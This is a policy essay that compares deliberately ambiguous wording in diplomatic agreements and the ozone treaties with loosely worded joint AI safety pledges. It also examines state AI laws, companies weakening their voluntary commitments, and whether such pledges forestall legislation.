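Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators deliberately leave open so that parties who disagree can sign the same text. Each side can then tell its own people that it won the point, and they can postpone the argument. Diplomats have many ways of doing this. Bellinger (2016), in *Climate Change Agreements*, describes a paper by Sue Biniaz, the top environmental lawyer at the US State Department for more than 25 years. According to its title, the paper covers punctuation and 30 other ways climate negotiators have resolved their differences.

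Writers usually credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, but they often say only that it is attributed to him, so he may not have coined it. He used the method in November 1973, after the Yom Kippur War, when he helped Egypt and Israel agree to discuss a "return to the October 22 positions" as part of a wider agreement on separating their armies. Egypt took this to mean that Israel had to go back to the lines of 22 October, while Israel took it to mean that the two sides would negotiate new lines. Kissinger did not invent the method, since the most famous example dates from 1967, when he was still a professor at Harvard.

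### Resolution 242

In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. By November the UN Security Council had five competing drafts on how to make peace. It unanimously adopted a British one as *Resolution 242* (1967), which calls for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The dispute is over the missing "the" before "territories". Withdrawal "from the territories" would have meant all of them, but the adopted wording could mean only some.

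Both readings have support elsewhere in the text. Arab governments could point to the preamble, which emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". Israel could point to the right of every state to live "within secure and recognized boundaries", which suggests that the boundaries still had to be agreed.

The record of the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967) shows that the delegates knew they read the draft resolution differently. Before the vote, India's representative said that he understood it to require withdrawal from "all the territories" and that India would vote on that basis. The Soviet Union supported the text "as interpreted by the representative of India". Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, replied that negotiators had "deliberately and not accidentally excluded" the words India wanted to read into it. Lord Caradon, who sponsored the draft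 for Britain, declined to choose between them. He told the Council that every delegation had its own interpretation and that only the resolution itself would bind them.

The French version has "des territoires occupés", which normally means "from the occupied territories". France's representative argued that this version was equally authentic and left no room for ambiguity. However, the Council voted on the English text, according to Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict*. Argentina's position also weakened the French argument. Its representative voted in favour but would have preferred a clearer call for withdrawal from "all the territories", so he presumably did not think the text already contained one.

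Because the resolution was ambiguous, Israel, Egypt and Jordan were willing to receive the Council's mediator. Nigeria's representative, who had co-sponsored a clearer draft, admitted that the parties had not been ready to cooperate with a mediator on that draft's terms. The resolution also gave later negotiators a basic exchange of territory for peace. Egypt and Israel based their 1979 treaty on it, and Israel then returned all of Sinai.

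But the mediator never got a settlement, and Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel again in 1973. Almost sixty years after the vote, Israel still holds the West Bank and the Golan Heights, and the two readings are no closer. Adding "the" probably would not have changed this. Eban told the Council that a return to the situation of 4 June had no logical or moral basis, so Israel would probably have ignored a precise demand to return to it.

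### The Shanghai Communiqué

When President Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States still recognised the government in Taiwan as the government of all China. The visit ended with a joint text. In its passage on Taiwan, quoted in the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué* (2013), the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The American government "does not challenge that position".

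The US government could read this as a report of what Chinese people believed that took no position on who owned Taiwan, while the Chinese government could read it as American acceptance that Taiwan belonged to China.

The next sentences in Asia for Educators' *Shanghai Communiqué* are loose in a way more like the AI pledges. The United States affirmed the "ultimate objective" of withdrawing all its forces from Taiwan and promised to reduce them "as the tension in the area diminishes". The passage gives no date and does not specify who would judge whether the tension had diminished.

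Other parts of the communiqué were blunt. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it lists the two sides' different views on major international issues. The governments used ambiguous wording for Taiwan, a subject on which they could neither agree nor stay silent. None of the joint AI pledges lists disagreements among its signatories, so a reader of the Seoul commitments cannot tell which companies wanted a stricter text and which a looser one.

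The communiqué allowed the two governments to start dealing with each other while the United States kept its defence treaty with Taiwan for most of the decade. But it also disadvantaged people who had no part in the talks. According to PBS, Nixon and Kissinger went significantly further in private, assuring Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that they intended to open full diplomatic relations as soon as possible and were willing to sacrifice Taiwan to do so. Taiwan and American voters could not have learned this from the published text. Nixon could not deliver after the Watergate scandal, and full relations began only in 1979.

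The dispute over the verb returned that year. The English version of a new communiqué used "acknowledges", but the Chinese version used *chengren*, which can also mean "recognises", and the two governments still disagree about what the United States accepted. The 1972 sentence has also become less accurate. At the time, the governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent the whole of China, but many people in Taiwan now reject the idea that they belong to China.

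### The Good Friday Agreement

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a shared government for Northern Ireland after thirty years of violence. One of the hardest subjects was the weapons held by paramilitary groups, above all the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve the decommissioning of all paramilitary arms within two years of the referendums on the agreement. The obligation was loose despite its exact deadline, because a party could use all its influence, fail, and still have kept its promise.

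The Ulster Unionists, then the largest party in favour of staying in the United Kingdom, insisted that the IRA start disarming before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could join the government. On the last day of the talks, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, gave the Unionists' leader, David Trimble, a letter agreeing that disarmament should begin straight away. Sinn Féin answered that the letter was not part of the agreement, that it did not control the IRA, and that the text did not make disarmament a condition of office. Sinn Féin probably had the better case on the wording alone.

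Because of the ambiguity, both parties' leaders could recommend the agreement to their supporters. In the referendums, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Republic of Ireland approved it.

Years of crises followed. The new government took office only in December 1999, and Britain suspended it about ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The two-year deadline passed in May 2000. The IRA gave up its first weapons in October 2001, and in September 2005 an independent commission confirmed that it had disposed of the rest. By then the Ulster Unionists had lost their lead among unionist voters to a party that had opposed the agreement. Britain had suspended the shared government again in 2002, and it did not return until 2007.

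Even so, this is the most successful of the three texts. The parties eventually settled the question they had postponed, and large-scale violence did not return in the meantime. They also had an independent commission that could confirm when the weapons were gone.

### What loose wording does after the signing

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often ambiguity works, because the agreements that achieved nothing are mostly forgotten. Linos and Pegram provide a better test, using the accidental mix of firm and flexible wording in the 1991 guidelines on human rights institutions to find out how governments respond to each.

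The researchers checked the institutions of 107 countries for 22 safeguards. The guidelines recommend eight firmly, mostly with the verb "shall", including a broad human rights mandate and the power to investigate. They recommend nine loosely, mostly with "may", including the power to hear complaints from individuals. They omit the other five, such as protecting officials from dismissal without cause. Experts the researchers surveyed rated the firmly worded safeguards as no easier to introduce than the loosely worded ones, so the governments were probably not just choosing the easy ones.

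In countries that set up an institution after 1991, a safeguard worded firmly in the guidelines had a 74% chance of being included, compared with 55% for one the guidelines did not mention. Loosely worded safeguards were no more likely to be included than unmentioned ones.

Linos and Pegram also compared institutions created before and after the guidelines. The table shows the chance that an institution had a given safeguard.

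| Wording in the guidelines | Democracies, before | Democracies, after | Authoritarian states, before | Authoritarian states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 65% | 76% | 65% | 81% |
| Loose | 65% | 64% | 64% | 44% |

On these figures, a typical authoritarian state's institution gained about 1.3 of the eight firmly worded safeguards and lost about 1.8 of the nine loosely worded ones. The researchers suspect that governments that disliked oversight adopted the safeguards monitors could easily check and skimped on the rest. They treat this as tentative because different countries acted before 1991 than later.

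Before Chile created its human rights institute in 2009, a minister openly used the guidelines' loose wording to defend a weaker institution, arguing that it did not need to hear individual complaints. The law left that power out, although a UN representative had warned that Chile's institute would be the only one in Latin America without it. A manager at an AI company could similarly use "as appropriate" to argue against an engineer who wanted more testing.

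In a summary for general readers, Linos and Pegram wrote that compromises of this kind will "at best, not help your cause". That is probably too strong a verdict on constructive ambiguity. Governments did not negotiate the 1991 wording, so the study cannot show the benefit of using loose wording to make an agreement possible. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have set up institutions sooner if the firm recommendations had been more flexible. They also caution that their finding on loose wording might not hold for agreements that governments took more part in drafting. The same caution applies to the AI pledges, because a signatory drafted at least one of them.

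More encouragingly, governments followed firm wording in a document with no legal force. Linos and Pegram suspect that grades helped. A network of peer institutions gave an A to each institution that had every firmly worded safeguard, and an A brought status and the right to speak in some UN bodies. AI companies also get grades, but from outside critics, and a good grade does not admit them to anything.

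Loose wording can also cause trouble much later, when the parties have to carry out the agreement. Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, observed that no empirical study had examined whether constructive ambiguity can become destructive. He studied the water agreement in the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. The two countries promised to cooperate in finding Jordan another 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year, but did not specify its source or who would pay. The treaty also had no rule for sharing a shortage. In the drought of 1999 Israel announced that it would cut deliveries to Jordan, Jordan protested, and Israel eventually backed down.

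A gap like this matters little in a wet year, just as the vagueness of "appropriate testing" matters little while every model passes its tests. The wording becomes a problem when a test result is worrying, a rival is about to release its own model, and the company has to decide whether two more months of testing would be "appropriate".

### Adversaries and competitors

The phrase "appropriate testing" made a deal possible for the five firms in the earlier example, as "territories" did for the Security Council. Like ambiguity in diplomatic texts, loose wording in pledges can also give people who disagree a common vocabulary, so that companies with very different thresholds can at least compare them. It can postpone disputes that nobody can settle yet, such as how much risk is intolerable.

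The differences lie mostly in who signs and what happens afterwards.

| Question | Diplomatic texts | Joint AI pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Who insists on the strict reading? | Usually an opposing party to the deal | Mostly outsiders, and sometimes a more careful rival |
| Do the parties know each other's readings? | Usually, because each announces its own | Only where companies publish detailed policies |
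| What happens without a deal? | Fighting may start or resume | Companies carry on as before, or a legislature acts |
| Who takes up the postponed question? | A mediator, a commission or further talks | A later summit, a meeting of the companies, or nobody |

Diplomatic texts and company pledges differ most in whether any party has a reason to insist on the stricter reading. Egypt wanted Sinai back and was not going to drop its reading of Resolution 242. AI companies may all prefer the lenient reading of a pledge because it requires less of them. If so, the vague wording hides a disagreement between the companies and the public, rather than bridging one among the signatories. The pledge was made for the public's benefit, but the public had no part in negotiating it. A government that convened the pledge could speak for the public, but it has usually announced a success already and has little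 reason to point out that a company is reading the text leniently.

A careful company has some reason to hold its rivals to the strict reading, since a careless one can release its models sooner and more cheaply. But it needs to know what the others are doing, and OpenAI complained two months after signing the 2026 accord that it did not. It also needs some way to respond. Linos and Pegram point out that a government can credibly offer to keep a truce only as long as its enemy does. If an AI company offered to keep up its safety testing only as long as a rival did, and then stopped because the rival had, the public would be exposed to two careless companies instead of one.

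The public's absence only partly distinguishes the pledges from diplomatic texts, because diplomats often reach ambiguous deals at the expense of people who are not in the room. The people of Northern Ireland did vote on the Good Friday Agreement. But Syria's representative complained to the UN Security Council in 1967 that the Palestinians were "totally absent from the picture", and Resolution 242 refers to them only through "the refugee problem". Taiwan had no say in the Shanghai Communiqué either. The precedent therefore reflects somewhat badly on companies that cite it.

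The delegates of 1967 also put their conflicting interpretations on the record, so anyone could see which question remained open. In 2023, companies promised to give "significant attention" to five risks, but the text did not require them to explain what they would count as significant. Under the Seoul commitments, the companies that published a framework showed how they read the text, but nobody can tell how the others read it.

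A vague agreement that ends a war may save lives from the day it takes effect, even if the parties never settle the underlying dispute, whereas a vague pledge to test AI models prevents nothing on the day companies sign it. The alternative to a pledge may also be better than the alternative to a peace agreement, because a legislature might pass a law if companies don't agree on a pledge. Where such a law is unlikely, the case for a vague pledge is stronger.

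A less admired kind of diplomacy may offer a closer parallel. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional arms control, argues that states compromise on weak international institutions that seem to exist "for show" when they face social pressure to create an institution but disagree about whether it is a good idea. AI companies are in a similar position when a government invites them to sign a safety pledge and they disagree about how much is needed, and a weak text lets all of them relieve the pressure.

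Signatories could use the same ambiguous clause constructively, wanting to return to the open question or at least expecting someone to make them. They could also sign only to relieve the pressure on them, in which case they have no need to return to the question afterwards. Outsiders usually cannot tell which from the wording, but they can watch whether the companies return to the subject when nobody is pressing them.

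### How a vague pledge could be constructive

The British and South Korean governments left "intolerable" undefined at the Seoul summit, and so got several companies to write down for the first time what they would consider too dangerous. Most of those companies would presumably have refused a precise common threshold. California later made such documents compulsory for large developers.

A defender of the pledges could reasonably compare them to Resolution 242, whose vague principle of 1967 led to a precise treaty in 1979. Israel completed its withdrawal from Sinai in 1982. On this view, vague wording is useful if it keeps a subject open for negotiation until the parties are ready to agree on exact terms.

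But Egypt and Israel each had something the other wanted, and nobody bargains with the AI companies in that way. For a pledge to work like this, someone who holds the strict reading would need something to offer the companies or withhold from them. A government that buys a lot of AI could refuse to buy from a company that tests too little. A company that already meets the strict reading could publish its methods and press its rivals to match them, though it would have less power over them than a large customer would.

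The companies would also have to say how they interpret the pledge when they sign it, as India and Israel did at the Security Council. For "appropriate testing", a paragraph from each company on what it considers appropriate would be enough to show where they disagree. The public would also learn something useful if a company refused to write one.

The open question would need a date and a body responsible for returning to it. Without a date, companies can't be embarrassed by a missed deadline. Northern Ireland's parties missed their two-year deadline by more than five years, but the delay was obvious to everyone, and the pressure on the IRA continued.

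Finally, the convenor should be exact about everything except the few points that the signatories cannot settle. If companies behave like the authoritarian governments that Linos and Pegram studied, they will put their effort into the clauses that outsiders can check and do less on the others. Under a pledge with a firm duty to publish a report and a loose duty to test, for example, companies might write longer reports but test less.

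The Seoul commitments came closest to meeting these conditions, since companies had to write down how they interpreted them by a fixed date. Ministers also promised shared thresholds that could have settled the postponed question, but apparently never set them.

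## Whether loose pledges become precise later

When Zuckerberg called the 2026 accord a start, he was using an old defence of loose texts. Reluctant parties can accept a loose text, which then requires them to attend meetings, share data and write reports. As they learn more, they can replace the loose clauses with exact ones. International lawyers call this kind of treaty a framework convention. Governments agree on general principles, then add specific duties in separate agreements called protocols.

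The least willing party is the weak point in this defence. In the five-firm example, the most reluctant firm would accept a precise duty only at level 2, and two years of meetings alone will not persuade it to accept level 6. Something else has to raise the level it will accept during that time. The ozone treaties are the best-known case of this happening.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention. It requires them to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer, and to cooperate on research, but it does not require any cuts in production.

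The negotiators had tried and failed to write a protocol on CFCs at the same time. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed restricting CFCs in spray cans, which most of them had already done. The European Community proposed a cap on CFC production capacity, which its factories could meet for years because they had capacity to spare. Each side wanted the rule that required the least change from it. But a resolution adopted at Vienna asked the UN Environment Programme to reopen the talks, with the aim of a protocol in 1987.

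The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 capped each industrial country's consumption of five CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, at 80% of that level from mid-1993 and at 50% from mid-1998. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so anyone with the figures can calculate it. A country that made 100 tonnes in 1986, imported 20 and exported 30 consumed 90, and from mid-1998 it could consume at most 45. The real calculation adds the five gases together, weighting each by how much ozone it destroys.

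The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting gases ten extra years to make the required cuts. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Scientific panels had to review the evidence at least every four years, and a large enough majority could then tighten the cuts for every party without a new treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined.

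Governments agreed in Montreal to a precise duty to cut CFCs while the science was still unsettled, and they included a procedure for changing the numbers. The popular explanation is that the ozone hole frightened them into acting, and British scientists had published their discovery of it in May 1985, two months after Vienna. But when governments signed, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The strongest evidence, from research flights over Antarctica, came out about two weeks later. The proof explains the later tightening much better than it explains the first dated cuts.

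The threat of American regulation probably did more to change the companies' minds. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the settlement required the agency to decide by a deadline in 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers that expected rules at home had a good reason to want the same rules for their European competitors, and in 1986 their trade association supported an international limit. DuPont, the largest producer, said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Companies that had been very reluctant would now accept stricter limits, because the alternative to a treaty had become worse and the cost of complying had fallen.

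The climate convention began in much the same way but moved more slowly. In 1992 industrial countries accepted the "aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol followed five years later with dated targets, but none for developing countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Both countries joined the looser Paris Agreement of 2015, under which governments went back to setting their own targets.

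A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas every economy depended on fossil fuels, which had no cheap substitute in the 1990s. Kyoto also had no restrictions on trade with countries that didn't join. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, which gives oil exporters something close to a veto.

Frontier AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few producers. In most other respects it is closer to the climate problem, since it is spreading through the whole economy and no substitute offers the same abilities without the danger. It also has no standard unit of measurement comparable to the tonne.

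### From safety frameworks to state law

The Montreal Protocol added precise terms to the Vienna Convention, but no later agreement has done the same for the AI pledges. The Seoul text restated the 2023 commitments in softer language, the New Delhi pledge tightened nothing, and the accord started over with statements of belief. State legislatures instead made one pledge binding by requiring the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul.

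California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The Seoul text never defined "severe" risk, but the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

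| Law | What it makes precise | What it leaves to the company | Connection with the joint pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Which developers it covers, what counts as catastrophic, and when they must report | Where each threshold lies, which tests to run, when to halt | Makes the framework promised at Seoul a legal duty |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, in force from January 2027) | A 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, and a state office to oversee developers | Largely the same matters | Mostly indirect, through California's text |
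| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | A duty to produce safety reports | Probably much the same matters | Two companies that signed all three pledges supported it |

These precise requirements all concern procedure. The California law requires a company to describe its thresholds but does not set any, so OpenAI and Meta could keep their quite different thresholds for chemical weapons. The law also probably exempts most of the Seoul signatories that never published a framework, since few of them have enough revenue to meet its revenue test.

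The Seoul pledge deserves only part of the credit for California's law. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, the state's legislature was already considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required written safety protocols. Newsom vetoed that bill, which was stricter in several ways than SB 53, the law that came out of the argument that followed. The pledge probably made the later law easier for companies to accept, since those that had already published a safety framework would have to do little more to meet a legal duty to have one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did.

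New York's law became looser after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that it would be amended. The amendments removed that prohibition, reduced the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million, and brought the text close to California's. Although a law doesn't need companies' signatures, a governor can still insist on wording that companies will tolerate.

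By the spring of 2026 some companies were encouraging states to copy one another. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both came out in favour of the Illinois bill in the same week of May. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that agreement among several big states would "de facto create a national standard", which he called "reverse federalism". According to Axios, the leading laboratories found such a standard acceptable. Their acceptance supports starting with loosely worded pledges, since companies that have grown used to a practice may stop resisting a law that requires it. It also suggests that the requirements spreading among the states are fairly undemanding.

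California has also given a more exact meaning to "independent", one of the vaguest words in the accord. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which created state schemes to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The accord does not refer to these schemes, although the companies signed it 20 days after Newsom signed the bills.

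Drafts in Congress would go further than the state laws. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a discussion draft of June 2026 would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, then moved its safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office says their package would replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

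A federal law that replaces state laws could loosen the rules as easily as tighten them. Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it would override only less strict state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

### Promises that companies took back

While states were making frameworks compulsory, some companies were removing the firmest promises from theirs. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, but the new policy added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals.

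Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. The first reason has some force, because if one careful company stops and three careless ones carry on, the models reach the public anyway and the careful company loses its influence over how that happens.

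But the same reasoning strongly supports a joint promise. A company that will not stop alone might still sign "we will pause if the other five do". The accord that Anthropic signed seven months later contains no such promise. Competition law may partly explain this. According to Lau and colleagues, about ten days before the accord, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Nobody has shown that this suit kept a pause out of the accord, but any lawyer advising a signatory would have mentioned it.

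Other companies have loosened some commitments and extended others. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation. Companies seem more willing to cover new dangers than to keep a promise that might require them to stop while a rival continues.

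SB 53, California's AI safety law, does little to stop companies from dropping their promises. It penalises a company for breaking its framework, but the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so California probably could not have enforced the promise Anthropic dropped. Penalising companies for breaking their frameworks also gives them a reason to put more ambitious promises in voluntary documents instead.

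A company can also act more strictly than it has promised. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026 and, three days later, announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. No joint pledge contained a precise test that required either step. People who welcomed both decisions would still have no way to know whether OpenAI would make them again.

### How a pledge can keep the law away

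The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the opposing theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They argue that companies may restrain themselves voluntarily so that demanding a law is never worth the trouble.

In one model, companies first choose how much to do voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise a campaign for regulation. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard. Companies can therefore avoid the law by doing just enough voluntarily that the extra benefit the public would get from regulation doesn't cover the cost of a campaign.

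Suppose a law would require testing at level 6, each level gives the public one unit of benefit, and campaigning for the law would use up four units. If companies do no voluntary testing, a campaign brings a net benefit of 6 − 4 = 2 units, so people campaign. If companies already test at level 2, the law would add only four units, leaving no net benefit, so people don't campaign.

The public ends up with two units either way. The companies test at level 2 instead of level 6 and save whatever they would have spent on lobbying. If they go to level 2.5 to be safe, both sides are better off than under the law. Forestalling a law can therefore raise welfare, because a smaller improvement may be worth more than a larger one that takes an expensive fight to win. Maxwell and colleagues set out the conditions under which this holds.

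They also found some evidence for the mechanism in American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. Releases fell more where conservation groups had more members, and the researchers took higher membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation.

Loose wording can destroy the benefit. If the public believes that "appropriate testing" means level 2 when the companies test at level 0, it does not campaign and gets nothing, although a campaign would have brought two units. The result also depends on the companies continuing to test once the threat has passed. Federal law required factories to report their toxic releases, so people deciding whether to campaign had figures to use, but readers of an AI pledge usually have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. A pledge precise enough to check may therefore be a fair substitute for a law that is hard to obtain, while a vague one may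 delay the law without replacing it.

### Did the 2023 commitments forestall a law?

Congress passed no general rules on AI safety after the July 2023 commitments, as the theory would predict. But in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This made part of the red-teaming commitment a legal duty after about three months, faster than the ozone treaties. Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office, so the duty lasted about 15 months.

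There is also little reason to think that Congress would have acted without the pledge. It has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), an AP report published in Business Standard. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, with little result, and a bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. The 2023 commitments may have made inaction more comfortable, but there is no sign in this record that they stopped a law that was about to pass.

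### The day of the accord

September 2026 looks like a much better case for the theory. On 29 September, the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have required frontier developers to give a new federal AI Safety Board access to their models at least 45 days before release. The bill would also have required them to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill did not pass. *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the exchange on the Senate floor, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports the same account from Warner's office.

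A simple cause-and-effect explanation is unlikely because the exchange took place before the White House released the accord. In his speech, Roll Call reports, Cruz said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, wanted a federal law to deal with state laws as well, and warned against legislating hastily. None of these reported reasons concerned the accord. He also said he was still working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with senators from both parties.

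The draft under discussion in those wider talks would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 11 September, about two weeks before Zuckerberg's conversation at the state dinner, participants disagreed over how far to go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the early morning of the signing.

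On 16 September, Republican Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models. Paul objected that the requirement might also cover search engines and medical software, Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.

Both senators had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. This is a pure case of Underdal's law, because any of the hundred senators could veto the request. Warner said he had "pared down" his bill as far as possible, as a convenor would, and it still failed. Because one objection was enough to block it, the failure is very weak evidence about whether a majority would have voted for the bill.

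The better evidence for forestalling legislation comes from the House of Representatives. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised that lawmakers would keep deliberating but did not commit to any bill. Instead, he praised the companies' "statement of principles" and its "robust internal controls". Johnson had discussed worries about regulation with Zuckerberg five days earlier. Trump also told reporters after the lunch that there was broad agreement on "self-regulation", according to an AP report in Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

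Both politicians used the pledge as a reason not to legislate, as the theory predicts. But Trump had dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" two weeks earlier, so the pledge was probably more an excuse for his position than the cause of it.

The theory assumes that companies want to avoid regulation, which also fits two of the signatories badly. In June, OpenAI had recommended mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing the same month. Both companies may have hoped, as DuPont perhaps did, for rules that would bind their competitors too. Zuckerberg, who opposed an independent regulator, fits the theory much better.

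The accord did not end the pressure on its signatories either. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas in October for documents about their security incidents. On the day of the signing, the Republican senator Josh Hawley had called for mandatory testing. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time, and Thom Tillis, another Republican senator, told reporters that finding out which self-imposed rules the industry could work with was a way to start the process.

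The November elections then raised the threat of regulation. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Exactly a month after the vote, the White House announced the accord's first deadlines. The election may help explain why the companies were willing to accept them, much as the threat of American rules had influenced the CFC producers.

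The threat of federal legislation is still limited, because Trump can veto any bill and the Democrats' 56 senators are too few to override him or even to end a filibuster. But Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, and states have already turned one loose promise into law. The Democrats' state victories probably give the companies more reason to offer further dates than anything Congress is likely to pass in 2027.

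## What broad sign-up gains and what it costs

A convenor is sometimes right to accept looser wording in return for more signatures, because an extra signatory can make a pledge more useful to the other companies and to the public. But an extra signatory can also get credit for signing without promising anything new.

### What extra signatures can buy

The most obvious benefit of broad sign-up is that fewer companies gain an advantage by staying out. If a testing duty delays every signatory's models by two months, a company that refuses to sign can release earlier and win customers from the signatories, which may then regret signing. Once that company signs and complies, it loses this advantage. But broad sign-up brings this benefit only if the duty burdens signatories. If they promise only "appropriate testing", they can release their models just as fast as companies that haven't signed,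 so staying out gives no advantage in the first place.

Companies in one industry also share a reputation. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jean Bélanger, who led the Canadian producers' association, warned that one careless paint company would get them all "tarred by the same brush" (quoted in *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Kernaghan Webb). Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. AI developers are probably in the same position, since an incident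 at one laboratory now leads people to question the others.

A signature also gives critics something to cite. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul, so critics can accuse them of breaking a promise by not publishing a framework, which they can't say of DeepSeek because it never signed. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral has yet published a framework in response, but critics can keep making the accusation with little effort.

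Broad sign-up also spreads a shared vocabulary, such as "thresholds", and extends a pledge across borders. A single pledge can cover companies in six countries, which would otherwise take a treaty or legislation in each country. But only three of the seven non-US companies that signed at Seoul in May 2024 published a framework, so much of the extra reach was nominal.

For most of these purposes, who signs matters more than how many sign. The Canadian association had 63 members in 1994, but they owned more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community as members. Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that these members were a small share of the world's governments but accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption.

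### The election accord of 2024

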